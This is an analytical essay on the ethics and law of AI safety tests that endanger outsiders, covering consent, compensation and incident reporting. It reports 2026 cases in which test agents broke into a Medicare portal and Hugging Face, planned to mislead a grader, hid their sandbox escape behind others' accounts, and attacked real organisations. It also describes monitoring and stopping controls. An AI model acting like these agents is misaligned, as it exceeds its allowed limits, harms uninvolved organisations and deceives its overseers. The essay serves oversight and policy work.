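Calabresi and Melamed judge efficiency by comparing total gains with total losses, though they accept that a society may also care about who gains and who loses. Hansson gives an example in which comparing totals seems insufficient. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman could fix the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion afterwards. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Yet a reasonable manager might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one man.

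Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, starts from this kind of complaint. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that, under this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person's objection is considered separately, so the slight discomforts of ten million people can't be added up to outweigh one man's death.

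Contractualists disagree about when to weigh a person's objection to a risk. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury from a falling aircraft part. Ex ante contractualists consider Jeb's prospects before any accident. His risk is tiny, so his objection is outweighed by the travellers' interest in flying. Ex post contractualists consider the roughly ten people whom falling parts will injure, each of whom can object to the full injury rather than to a small chance of it. That reasoning would make air travel wrong, along with many other ordinary activities.

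Endörfer thinks the ex post view can permit flying if victims are compensated. An injured farmer who receives enough to make up for his loss no longer has an objection that outweighs the travellers'. Endörfer also charges the ex ante view with callousness. Before anyone knows whom the debris will hit, promising $500,000 to each victim is worth the same as giving 50 cents to each person under the flight path. An ex ante contractualist therefore struggles to explain why Jeb should get more than 50 cents after losing his arm. One reply is that other people would still have a duty to help him. Endörfer answers that emergency aid falls far short of $500,000, and that a duty generous enough to provide that much would make flying acceptable on the ex post view too. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* also argues that contractualists should adopt the ex post view.

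The ex post view has more trouble with rare disasters. Endörfer applies it only to foreseeable harms, and in the simplest case a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1/*n* chance of suffering it. (He treats this as near certainty that someone will suffer, but if the risks are independent the chance is only about 63%.) Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a disaster strikes once in ten million runs. A developer that makes a million runs will probably never cause one, so the disaster is not foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, and he allows that outsiders' objections might then weaken as the probability falls. Yet ten developers that make ten million runs each would almost certainly cause a disaster. The strength of the complaint therefore depends on whether one assesses a single run, one company's runs or the whole industry's, and it is hard to see why that choice should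 matter to the people at risk. Nozick noticed that fear works in much the same way, since each act may be too unlikely to hurt anyone to worry them, while all the acts together are frightening.

The strength of a complaint also depends on how the risk is assessed. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that complaints should be discounted by the objective risk of harm, rather than by the risk suggested by the available evidence. Irregular's engineers did not know about the open connection, so they would have estimated the risk to real companies as close to zero. Steuwer's approach would seem to give those companies a stronger complaint, because the engineers' ignorance did not make the companies any safer.

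Hansson tries to avoid choosing between giving everyone a veto and adding up risks and benefits across people. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. He argues that a greater benefit to somebody else is not enough, because that standard would allow exploitation, but that requiring a greater benefit to the exposed person herself would stop nearly all traffic. He therefore allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do with one another. Similarly, a person who lives near a factory whose product she never uses may use something made in a factory near somebody else. These exchanges must be fair, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class that was only marginally better off than it would be outside that society. Hansson concludes that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system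 for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

One objection to Hansson's rule is that it permits almost any risk if the system is defined broadly enough. A developer could tell the moderator of the German wiki that AI will improve medicine, and count that as the exchange. Hansson admits that his rule is preliminary and needs more detail, but it still requires the developer to justify exposing this particular moderator and to show that the moderator gets a fair share of the benefits. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests identifying who bears a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The moderator bore the nuisance, decided nothing and probably gained very little, while OpenAI both decided and expected to benefit.

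### Who could agree on other people's behalf?

A government could agree on its citizens' behalf, roughly as it does when a town gets land for a park. Officials who must face voters have some reason to be careful, but a majority can still vote to put a risk on a few. Hansson describes a polluting factory that benefits Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear the entire health risk. Governments may also want the test results for themselves. AISI, for example, ran the live-internet tests itself. Official approval is a stronger justification if the office that grants it does not want the results, and if the people most at risk get something in return.

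Asking representatives of the people at risk would be a closer substitute for consent. Open-source maintainers and owners of small websites know what harm an intrusion does to them, and they could refuse a test or negotiate its terms. But somebody would have to choose the representatives before knowing which sites the agents will target, and the owner of a neglected wiki is unlikely to be represented.

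Seeking consent from an affected industry raises similar problems. Hugging Face can permit attacks on its own servers, but its users have not authorised it to expose their private files. An industry association is also likely to listen more to its largest members than to the badly defended ones that agents are most likely to harm.

The remaining substitute for actual consent is hypothetical consent, meaning that reasonable people would have agreed if asked. Nozick discusses legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would accept a pool of normal risks, in which each person gains the right to impose on others the same risks they may impose on him. That works for drivers, but the moderator of a wiki will never run a frontier model and so cannot impose the same risk in return. Hansson objects more generally that people differ in how they make decisions under uncertainty, so there may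 be no single answer about what they would accept. Testers also have an interest in concluding that people would agree. Hypothetical consent is probably more useful for ruling tests out than for approving them. A tester should not go ahead if a calm, well-informed outsider would plainly refuse, but the tester's belief that the outsider would agree is weak evidence that the test is acceptable.

These problems are harder to solve when a test can affect people in other countries. OpenAI's agents reached a wiki for German developers and an Australian government website. The American government could at most agree on behalf of Americans. The German and Australian governments have a better claim to speak for their own residents, but a developer can't know beforehand which countries an agent will reach, and asking every government would again let any one of them block the test.

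Governments could agree on standing terms under which each accepts a limited risk to its residents in exchange for precautions, information and payment. Countries without frontier developers would bear risks without imposing any, so by Hansson's standard they should get something extra, such as early access to the findings. Even then, a government that is not accountable to its people is a poor judge of what they would accept.

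### Do tests protect the people they endanger?

Developers can argue that a safety test protects the same outsiders it puts at risk. A test might expose a small company's old, badly defended server to an agent for a few hours. After release, anyone who got past the model's safeguards could use it against that server for years. If the test shows that the model can break into such machines, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or warn the makers of the software. The company never agreed to the test, but it may be safer as a result. If so, even someone who requires that the exposed person herself benefit more than she risks could accept the test.

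The argument depends on the developer acting on what it learns, and on a closed test being less informative. Its weakest assumption is that the later harm was coming anyway. A developer that tests a dangerous model it plans to release is taking credit for reducing a danger that it created and could avoid entirely by not releasing the model.

Rivals often release similar models soon afterwards, so defenders need to know what such models can do. Developers can use this argument to justify a test, but only if the findings reach the defenders. A result that a developer keeps to itself protects outsiders only from that developer's own model.

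The argument also fits some of the 2026 cases poorly. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the test could not make that model's release safer, although OpenAI may have learned something about later models. The tasks in which agents reached the German wiki or looked for a way out in May did not measure a danger to anyone.

### An example with numbers

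Suppose a test gives each of 1,000 website owners a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million, so the total expected loss is $1 million. The test also has expected benefits of $5 million, which leaves an expected net benefit of $4 million. These figures are invented.

| Who benefits | Expected loss to the owners | Benefit to the owners | Benefit to others | Net result for the owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
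| The same owners, through averted harm | 1 | 5 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Other people, through averted harm | 1 | 0 | 5 | −1 | +4 |
| Mostly the tester, through sales | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | +4 |

If the same owners benefit, each faces an expected loss of $1,000 and an expected gain of $5,000, so an ex ante contractualist sees no good objection to the test. An ex post contractualist expects one owner to lose $1 million. But without the test, about five owners would each lose that much after release, so the unlucky owner's burden is no heavier than theirs. Nozick would still want the tester to compensate that owner, who should not have to pay for everyone else's safety.

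If only other people benefit, the test still counts as efficient, because the winners could compensate the owners and have $4 million left. Nozick thinks those who benefit should actually pay. Full compensation would cost them $1 million, but the owners might have held out for $2 million or $3 million in a real negotiation. Hansson would also consider the owners' share of the benefits, and would not allow the test if they get none and no other part of the system makes up for it.

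The protective argument fails when most of the benefit is commercial, because the owners lose more than the test saves them. The tester would have to pay them at least $500,000 to leave them no worse off on average. If the test averted the full $5 million for the owners, any profit the tester also made would not harm them and would make compensation easier to afford. But the profit would also be a reason to distrust the tester's own estimates of the risk and the benefit.

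Suppose the tester in the first case could use a closed copy of the internet instead, with an expected loss to the owners of only $100,000. If the closed test averts the same $5 million at about the same cost to the tester, there is no reason to run the open one. In practice, the closed test may be less realistic and so avert less harm, say $4 million. The open test then still has the larger net benefit, at $4 million against $3.9 million. But it averts only $1 million more harm than the closed test, and it adds $900,000 of expected loss. The open test seemed to do five times as much good as harm, but compared with the closed test it does barely more good than harm, and a small error in the estimates would be enough to make the closed test the better choice.

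### Where the theories agree and divide

Under all of these theories, a risky test is harder to justify if a safer one would give the same information at about the same cost. Endörfer credits the philosopher Yunmeng Cai with the contractualist version, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would have brought a similar benefit. A tester also has no good excuse under these theories for not asking for consent when it knows whom its agents will affect and can easily ask them.

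Nozick, Calabresi and Melamed, and ex ante contractualists come close to agreeing that a tester should compensate the people it harms, but for different reasons. Nozick thinks the tester owes it to the victim. Calabresi and Melamed, when they consider efficiency alone, want the cost to fall on whoever can most cheaply avoid the accident, which is usually the tester when a sandbox fails to contain a model. Ex ante contractualists can support compensation in general but find it hard to explain why so much of it should go to the actual victim.

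The theories disagree about whether outsiders must gain from a test or only end up no worse off. Full compensation would leave them no worse off, but Hansson's rule requires that they get a fair share of the advantages. The theories also disagree about how much a small chance of a very large loss should count. Efficiency and ex ante contractualism both weight the loss by its probability. Nozick has no settled answer, and the answer from ex post contractualism depends on how many runs are judged together. The disagreement matters most for disasters that kill people or cost more than any developer could pay, because the tester can't make up for that harm afterwards.

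## Who must be told about a test or an accident, and how soon?

A developer can tell outside parties about a test even when it cannot ask their permission beforehand. How they can use that information depends mostly on when they get it.

A website operator who is told about a test in advance can make a backup, watch the logs more closely or ask the tester to stay away. The operator also knows whom to call if strange traffic appears. Advance notice works when the tester can identify the people the test is likely to affect. AISI left internet access open partly to let its agents download tools, so it could have told the main sites that host such tools to expect them.

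Advance notice doesn't help when nobody knows whom a test will reach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking up spending on skin medicines and had tried another agency first, so nobody planning the run would have thought to warn Services Australia. Warning everyone would hardly have helped either. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) has published a general alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing the risk. Organisations can use the advice to tighten their defences, but they cannot learn from it whether an agent is about to reach their systems.

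A tester could still notify a public authority, saying when a risky test will run, what the agents will try to do and which phone number will be answered at night. An organisation under attack could then ask the authority whether the intruder might be part of a test. That way, Hugging Face might have learned whose agents they were before OpenAI called on 20 July. A list of the tester's network addresses would have been less useful, because the agents sent their traffic through other people's accounts.

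Once an accident is under way, the people affected need an urgent warning. They need to know only which system the agent got into, roughly when, and how, to be able to disconnect a server, replace passwords and save logs before the system overwrites them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that several Australian government sites went offline in October for urgent repairs after researchers found flaws in a widely used programming language. The warning is urgent even if the agent has gone, because a criminal can use the same flaw until somebody repairs it.

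A full report can come later than the warning, since it should be accurate and complete, and that takes time. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held back the warning until it had enough facts for a report. The victim can use a full report to work out what it lost and whom it must tell in turn, and an authority can compare the report with those from other developers. A regulator that had received prompt reports about Irregular's exercises might have noticed that several developers shared a contractor.

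### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was for internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages document much of what happened next. A minister tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline in December.

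The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for health statistics. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, created a small test file on the server, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he believed it had not.

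OpenAI did not notice the breach for 54 days. The company found it while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early in September, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the portal at that point.

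At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", explained what the agent had done and offered a briefing. Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began investigating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September, when the agency also told the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

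Some of those nine days are understandable, because staff have to check the claims that strangers send to a public inbox. OpenAI also made its message easy to underrate by reporting a break-in by its own agent to an address where a hobbyist would report a bug. But an agency that reads its security inbox once a day will be slow to respond to any warning, and a weekend passed before anyone tested the claim. The messages also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

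Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to OpenAI wanting "more of the facts" before it contacted anyone affected. He then withdrew that justification, saying OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI sent a later alert to New South Wales within 48 hours.

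The original reason for waiting was weak even without hindsight. OpenAI had the records of what its agent did, and little in the email seems to have needed a month's work. The missing facts were mostly on the Services Australia server, where OpenAI could not properly look for them. By waiting, OpenAI also kept the only people who could have answered its questions out of the investigation.

Kwon agreed with the committee's suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written, which counts partly in the company's favour. To learn of such cases, a government depends heavily on the developer's willingness to look for them and admit to them.

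### OpenAI's notices to other organisations

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, including Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

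OpenAI ranks the cases by type and severity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company's search backward from July will go back to November 2025. At the hearing, Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates.

It makes sense to investigate the worst cases first, but a developer has to judge severity from its own records and may not know how much a system matters to its owner. The portal looked like a minor case, with mostly public statistics and no patients' records, and Albanese himself called the direct implications minor. The case still involved an intrusion into a government server through a flaw that anyone might have found.

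Ranking also matters much less for a short warning than for an investigation. OpenAI says that the review costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 processors. Sending a few lines to each organisation whose systems an agent entered would add almost nothing to that. OpenAI could send these warnings as soon as it finds a case and rank only the longer reports. It could reasonably wait to report agent spam and other mild cases, where the recipient would have nothing urgent to do.

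### What the laws require

Several governments have written reporting duties for AI developers, mainly with catastrophes in mind, so these duties don't easily fit a break-in that kills nobody.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers injury or death from loss of control of a model or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if it does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

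New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought its definitions close to California's, but its reporting deadline is much shorter. The EU AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its reporting deadline is vague, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies a number of days.

Data-breach law is older and broader, but it places the duty on whoever holds the data. In Australia, an organisation that suspects a breach of personal information has 30 days to assess it. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe the breach is notifiable, it must inform the privacy regulator and the individuals affected as soon as practicable, as the law firm JWS (2024) explains.

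| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Is the victim told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority | The law does not require it |
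| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The law does not require it |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Act does not require it |
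| EU Code of Practice | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | The Code does not require it |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for individuals at high risk | The data-protection authority | The data holder must tell those individuals |
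| Australian Privacy Act | A breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | The privacy regulator | The data holder must tell the individuals |

None of the four AI regimes requires a developer whose agent breaks into an organisation's systems to tell that organisation. An official in California could have a full report about a break-in while the server's owner knew nothing about it.

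When a reporting deadline starts matters as well as how long it is. If it runs from when the developer discovers an incident, a developer can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. Running it from the incident would be unfair, since OpenAI would have missed any plausible deadline for the Medicare breach before it knew about the breach. Australian privacy law offers a compromise by starting its 30-day assessment period when an organisation suspects a breach. Lawmakers could do the same for AI incidents, with a period much shorter than 30 days, and could separately require developers to search their records for incidents.

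A few other existing Australian duties came close to applying. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* includes reporting obligations for ransomware, but the agent had not demanded money. In Britain, a forthcoming bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and cover essential services such as health, energy and water, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The bill would speed up victims' reports, but only of attacks they had noticed.

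### Would these laws have covered the two cases?

SB 53 was already in force when the agent entered the Medicare portal, but the breach does not seem to meet any part of its definition. Nobody was hurt, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and the agent got around Services Australia's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. The RAISE Act would probably have given the same answer. (The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also listed a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only when this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.)

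The Code of Practice comes closer to covering this incident, because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. If this incident counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the AI Act doesn't cover models used for research or development before they reach the market, and this was an experimental model. Even if the Code did apply, the report would have gone to the EU, and nothing would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

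Data-breach law would not have helped either, if the agent did indeed see no personal information. If the agent had seen some, Services Australia would have had the duty to notify, but it knew nothing until September.

The Hugging Face intrusion was far more serious and is the better candidate for a report under SB 53. The agents planned to mislead the grader they thought was reading their transcripts, and they had been hiding their route out of the sandbox behind other people's accounts. ExploitGym is designed to provoke hacking, so OpenAI could not easily claim that it had set out to provoke deception. It is harder to judge whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A cautious developer would say it did, because 700 agents cooperating to attack a real company look like an early form of what the law is meant to catch. But a developer could also point out that the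 agents were pursuing test scores and did nothing close to catastrophic damage. If the law applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it recognised the agents as its own. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so outsiders cannot request a copy to check.

If the RAISE Act had been in force, the same argument would decide whether its definition covered the incident, and the deadline would have been 23 July. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts much better and would have set a deadline of 25 July. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, which may fall outside the AI Act. But the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that their part in the attack didn't count.

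OpenAI beat all of these deadlines in the Hugging Face case. It called the company the day it recognised the agents as its own and told the public the next day. The laws would have added a report to an authority, but Hugging Face would not have heard any sooner. A deadline would have made a difference in the Medicare case, but none of the laws clearly imposed one.

### What has Australia decided?

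Albanese's government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach and had the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) lead it. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, asked for advice on which incidents are serious enough to report, who should report them and to whom. They also covered what AI companies should tell the government during an incident. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

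News reports that day differed on what the government had committed to. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, and quoted Albanese saying that the recommendations included mandatory reporting. But Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes points out that this sets no rule or start date. By accepting the recommendation, the government has committed only to considering a reporting duty.

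The ministers went further than the recommendations. They announced that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, or that refuse independent checks of their models. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify. The government plans legislation for 2027. Australia therefore intends to have a reporting duty, but it had not settled the deadline for notification when it announced the plan, and parliament could narrow the proposal.

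The government has said more about the outline of that duty than about its details. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, lists six obligations for AI companies that the government will consider:

- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
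- allow independent assessments of models
- publish a safety framework
- respond to changes in standards and rules

The first of these could matter a good deal for tests because it would apply during development. The Medicare breach happened at that stage, so a duty that began only at release would not have covered it.

To strengthen the government's own defences, the review also recommends AI training for agency staff, stronger basic security and fewer government systems exposed to the internet. Under its recommendations, agencies in charge of national crisis plans should consider how AI changes the hazards in those plans, and report by the end of 2026. Australia's AI Safety Institute should consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. The review also recommends that officials consider changes to the criminal law, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model.

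The published recommendations do not settle whether the developer must tell the victim as well as the regulator. The distinction hardly mattered in the Medicare case, because the victim was a government agency, but it would matter for a private clinic or a small business. If the developer has to notify only the regulator, the regulator must then find the right person at the clinic and pass the message on. The government's handling of OpenAI's email suggests that this could take days. The simplest rule would be to require the developer to notify the regulator and the victim at the same time.

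A deadline also works only if the people bound by it can meet it. Services Australia assessed and processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required 30 days between July 2019 and June 2025, according to the audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Those breaches involved personal information, and most had nothing to do with AI. Still, if a large agency misses a legal deadline that often, a new deadline will need staff and penalties to support it.

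### Should a developer warn people before it has the facts?

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation spends $5,000 checking each alert, and that an early alert about a real intrusion saves it $100,000. An alert is then worth sending whenever the chance that it is real exceeds 5%. If one alert in five is real, each alert saves $15,000 on average after the cost of checking. This calculation leaves out the fact that people who receive too many false alarms stop reading them, so a developer should not write to every organisation whose name appears in an agent's log. But the risk of a false alarm was no reason to delay in the Medicare case, because OpenAI had a record of its agent breaking in.

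A developer can also give early notice accurately by stating what it does not yet know. It might give the name of the system, the time of access and a telephone number, and say that it is still investigating what the agent took. If the developer later finds that the agent read only public pages, it can withdraw the warning, and the recipient will have lost about an afternoon of work.

Another worry is that a warning could expose a flaw before its owner has repaired it. This is a good reason to delay a public announcement, and it may be a reason to give the technical details by phone instead of emailing them to a shared inbox, but it is not a reason to withhold the warning from the owner. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if the true figure is many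 times longer than ten hours, 29 days is a long time to leave an owner unaware of an open flaw. Telling the owner privately first and publishing after the repair deals with most of the problem. Flaws in software that thousands of organisations use are harder to handle, because telling all of them is almost the same as publishing the flaw. In that case the AI developer should tell the software's maker first, as OpenAI did when it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's package server.

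Fear of liability is probably the strongest reason for a company to stay quiet. Notifying others is close to admitting fault, and a company that does so promptly must act before its lawyers know how serious the admission is. That fear would explain the resistance to a wider investigation that Reuters' sources attributed partly to OpenAI's legal advisers, which the company denies. Without a legal duty to report, the company that discloses the most also looks the most dangerous. This may be partly why OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which would also bind their less forthcoming rivals.

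Australia already has one way to reduce that fear. When an organisation voluntarily shares information about an incident, the Cyber Security Act lets authorities use it to defend against attacks but limits its use in civil or regulatory enforcement, according to IT Brief Australia. The same law created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which studies serious incidents without assigning blame, as air-accident investigators do. HeadTopics reports that the new rules are also expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report AI incidents on time.

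The protection needs limits. The existing rule was designed to encourage organisations to share details of cyber incidents, and many of them will be victims, whereas a developer whose agent broke into someone's server has caused the harm. If prompt reporting freed the developer from paying for the damage, the victim would bear the cost. A better arrangement would reduce the regulator's fine for a company that reports quickly and leave the victim's claim for compensation untouched. It should also require the company to have kept its logs and to answer the victim's questions, so that a vague report isn't enough to reduce the fine.

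Smaller fines for companies that report promptly also have little effect if a company expects nobody to find out about an incident. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Services Australia might never have known there was anything to report. A smaller fine gives a developer a reason to come forward only if the penalty for an unreported incident is much larger and somebody else has a fair chance of discovering it.

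## What limits can be placed on a test before it runs?

Limits set before a test runs determine what the agents can reach, how long they can work, what will make the testers stop and, in the strictest cases, whether the test may happen at all. Notice, by contrast, helps outside parties cope with a test that somebody has already decided to run.

### From a checklist to a ban

Conditions on the test environment are the mildest limit, because a tester that meets them can still run any test it chooses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the conditions the company now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation. It also has the model look for holes in the sandbox and then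 try to escape. The escape attempt takes place without an internet connection and under close supervision, and the model is told to stop and report if it gets out. The evaluator also confirms that each task is solvable in principle.

The last condition matters for training as well. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models could cheat, and in simulations that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. In April, before any of the summer's incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

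Anthropic also wants the instructions to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, it gives the model reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 continued despite increasingly clear signs that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Written boundaries are easy to add and evidently help with some models, but they are a poor substitute for blocking internet access.

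Developers can limit the damage when a sandbox leaks by restricting the model's tools and running time. OpenAI's agents could leave notes for one another because their shared login let them write to the package server, although installing software normally requires only reading from it. The seven runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. An eight-hour cap would have cut all of them short, though perhaps not before the agent had reached a real system. But developers also want to know what a model can do in 30 hours, which such a cap would prevent them from testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that persistence lets a model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

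A stopping rule fixes in advance what will end a run, so that tired staff don't have to argue for stopping. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

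This rule might not have stopped the run behind the alert of 27 June, because the alert was real and staff only misjudged how much it mattered. A better rule would name the acts that end a run whatever the explanation, such as scanning any machine outside the exercise.

Speed is the other difficulty. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, so the whole process could take an hour. That would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to spread, but too slow for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which ran on 15 systems in about an hour. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the remaining delay is in deciding to give the order. Anthropic's new classifier for internal evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts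 a person. This will interrupt some harmless runs, which seems acceptable when a delay would put outside parties at risk.

Staged tests start small and widen only after a safe result. OpenAI did this with a long-running model that its employees were using. It paused their access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

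A small first stage is likely to reveal frequent misbehaviour but very unlikely to reveal a rare disaster. AISI's agents misbehaved in about one live-internet run in twelve, so a pilot of 30 runs would have had roughly a 92% chance of showing the problem, if somebody read the transcripts before starting the next batch. Anthropic's first count was one run in 23,500, which a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of catching. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs give about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*, so a tester would need some 70,000 clean runs to rule out a rate as high as Anthropic's.

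With all of these limits, the team that wants the result may also judge whether it has met the conditions. Requiring prior approval from someone outside the project is meant to fix that. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Approval from outside the company would be stricter. According to Biometric Update, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would have required developers to take part in federal testing before releasing certain models, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the ban would have applied to release, and an agent can break into a server long before its model is released.

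A ban is the strictest limit, and it needs a clear definition of what it forbids. An inspector can check whether a training cluster has a live internet connection, but checking compliance with a ban on "tests that might harm outsiders" would first require predicting what the agents will do.

### Should agents practise on the live internet?

Security companies have kept their sandboxes isolated for a generation so that the malicious software they study can't hurt anyone. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, reports that some specialists are now reconsidering that isolation for AI. Irregular's Lahav argues that testers must bring a model as close as possible to the threat they are trying to measure.

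He has a point, because an agent on the live internet has to find its own tools, pick useful information out of a lot of rubbish, and deal with people and with sites that change while it is working. An imitation network contains only what its builders thought to include. If a second model plays an open-source maintainer, its refusal is weak evidence that a tired volunteer would refuse.

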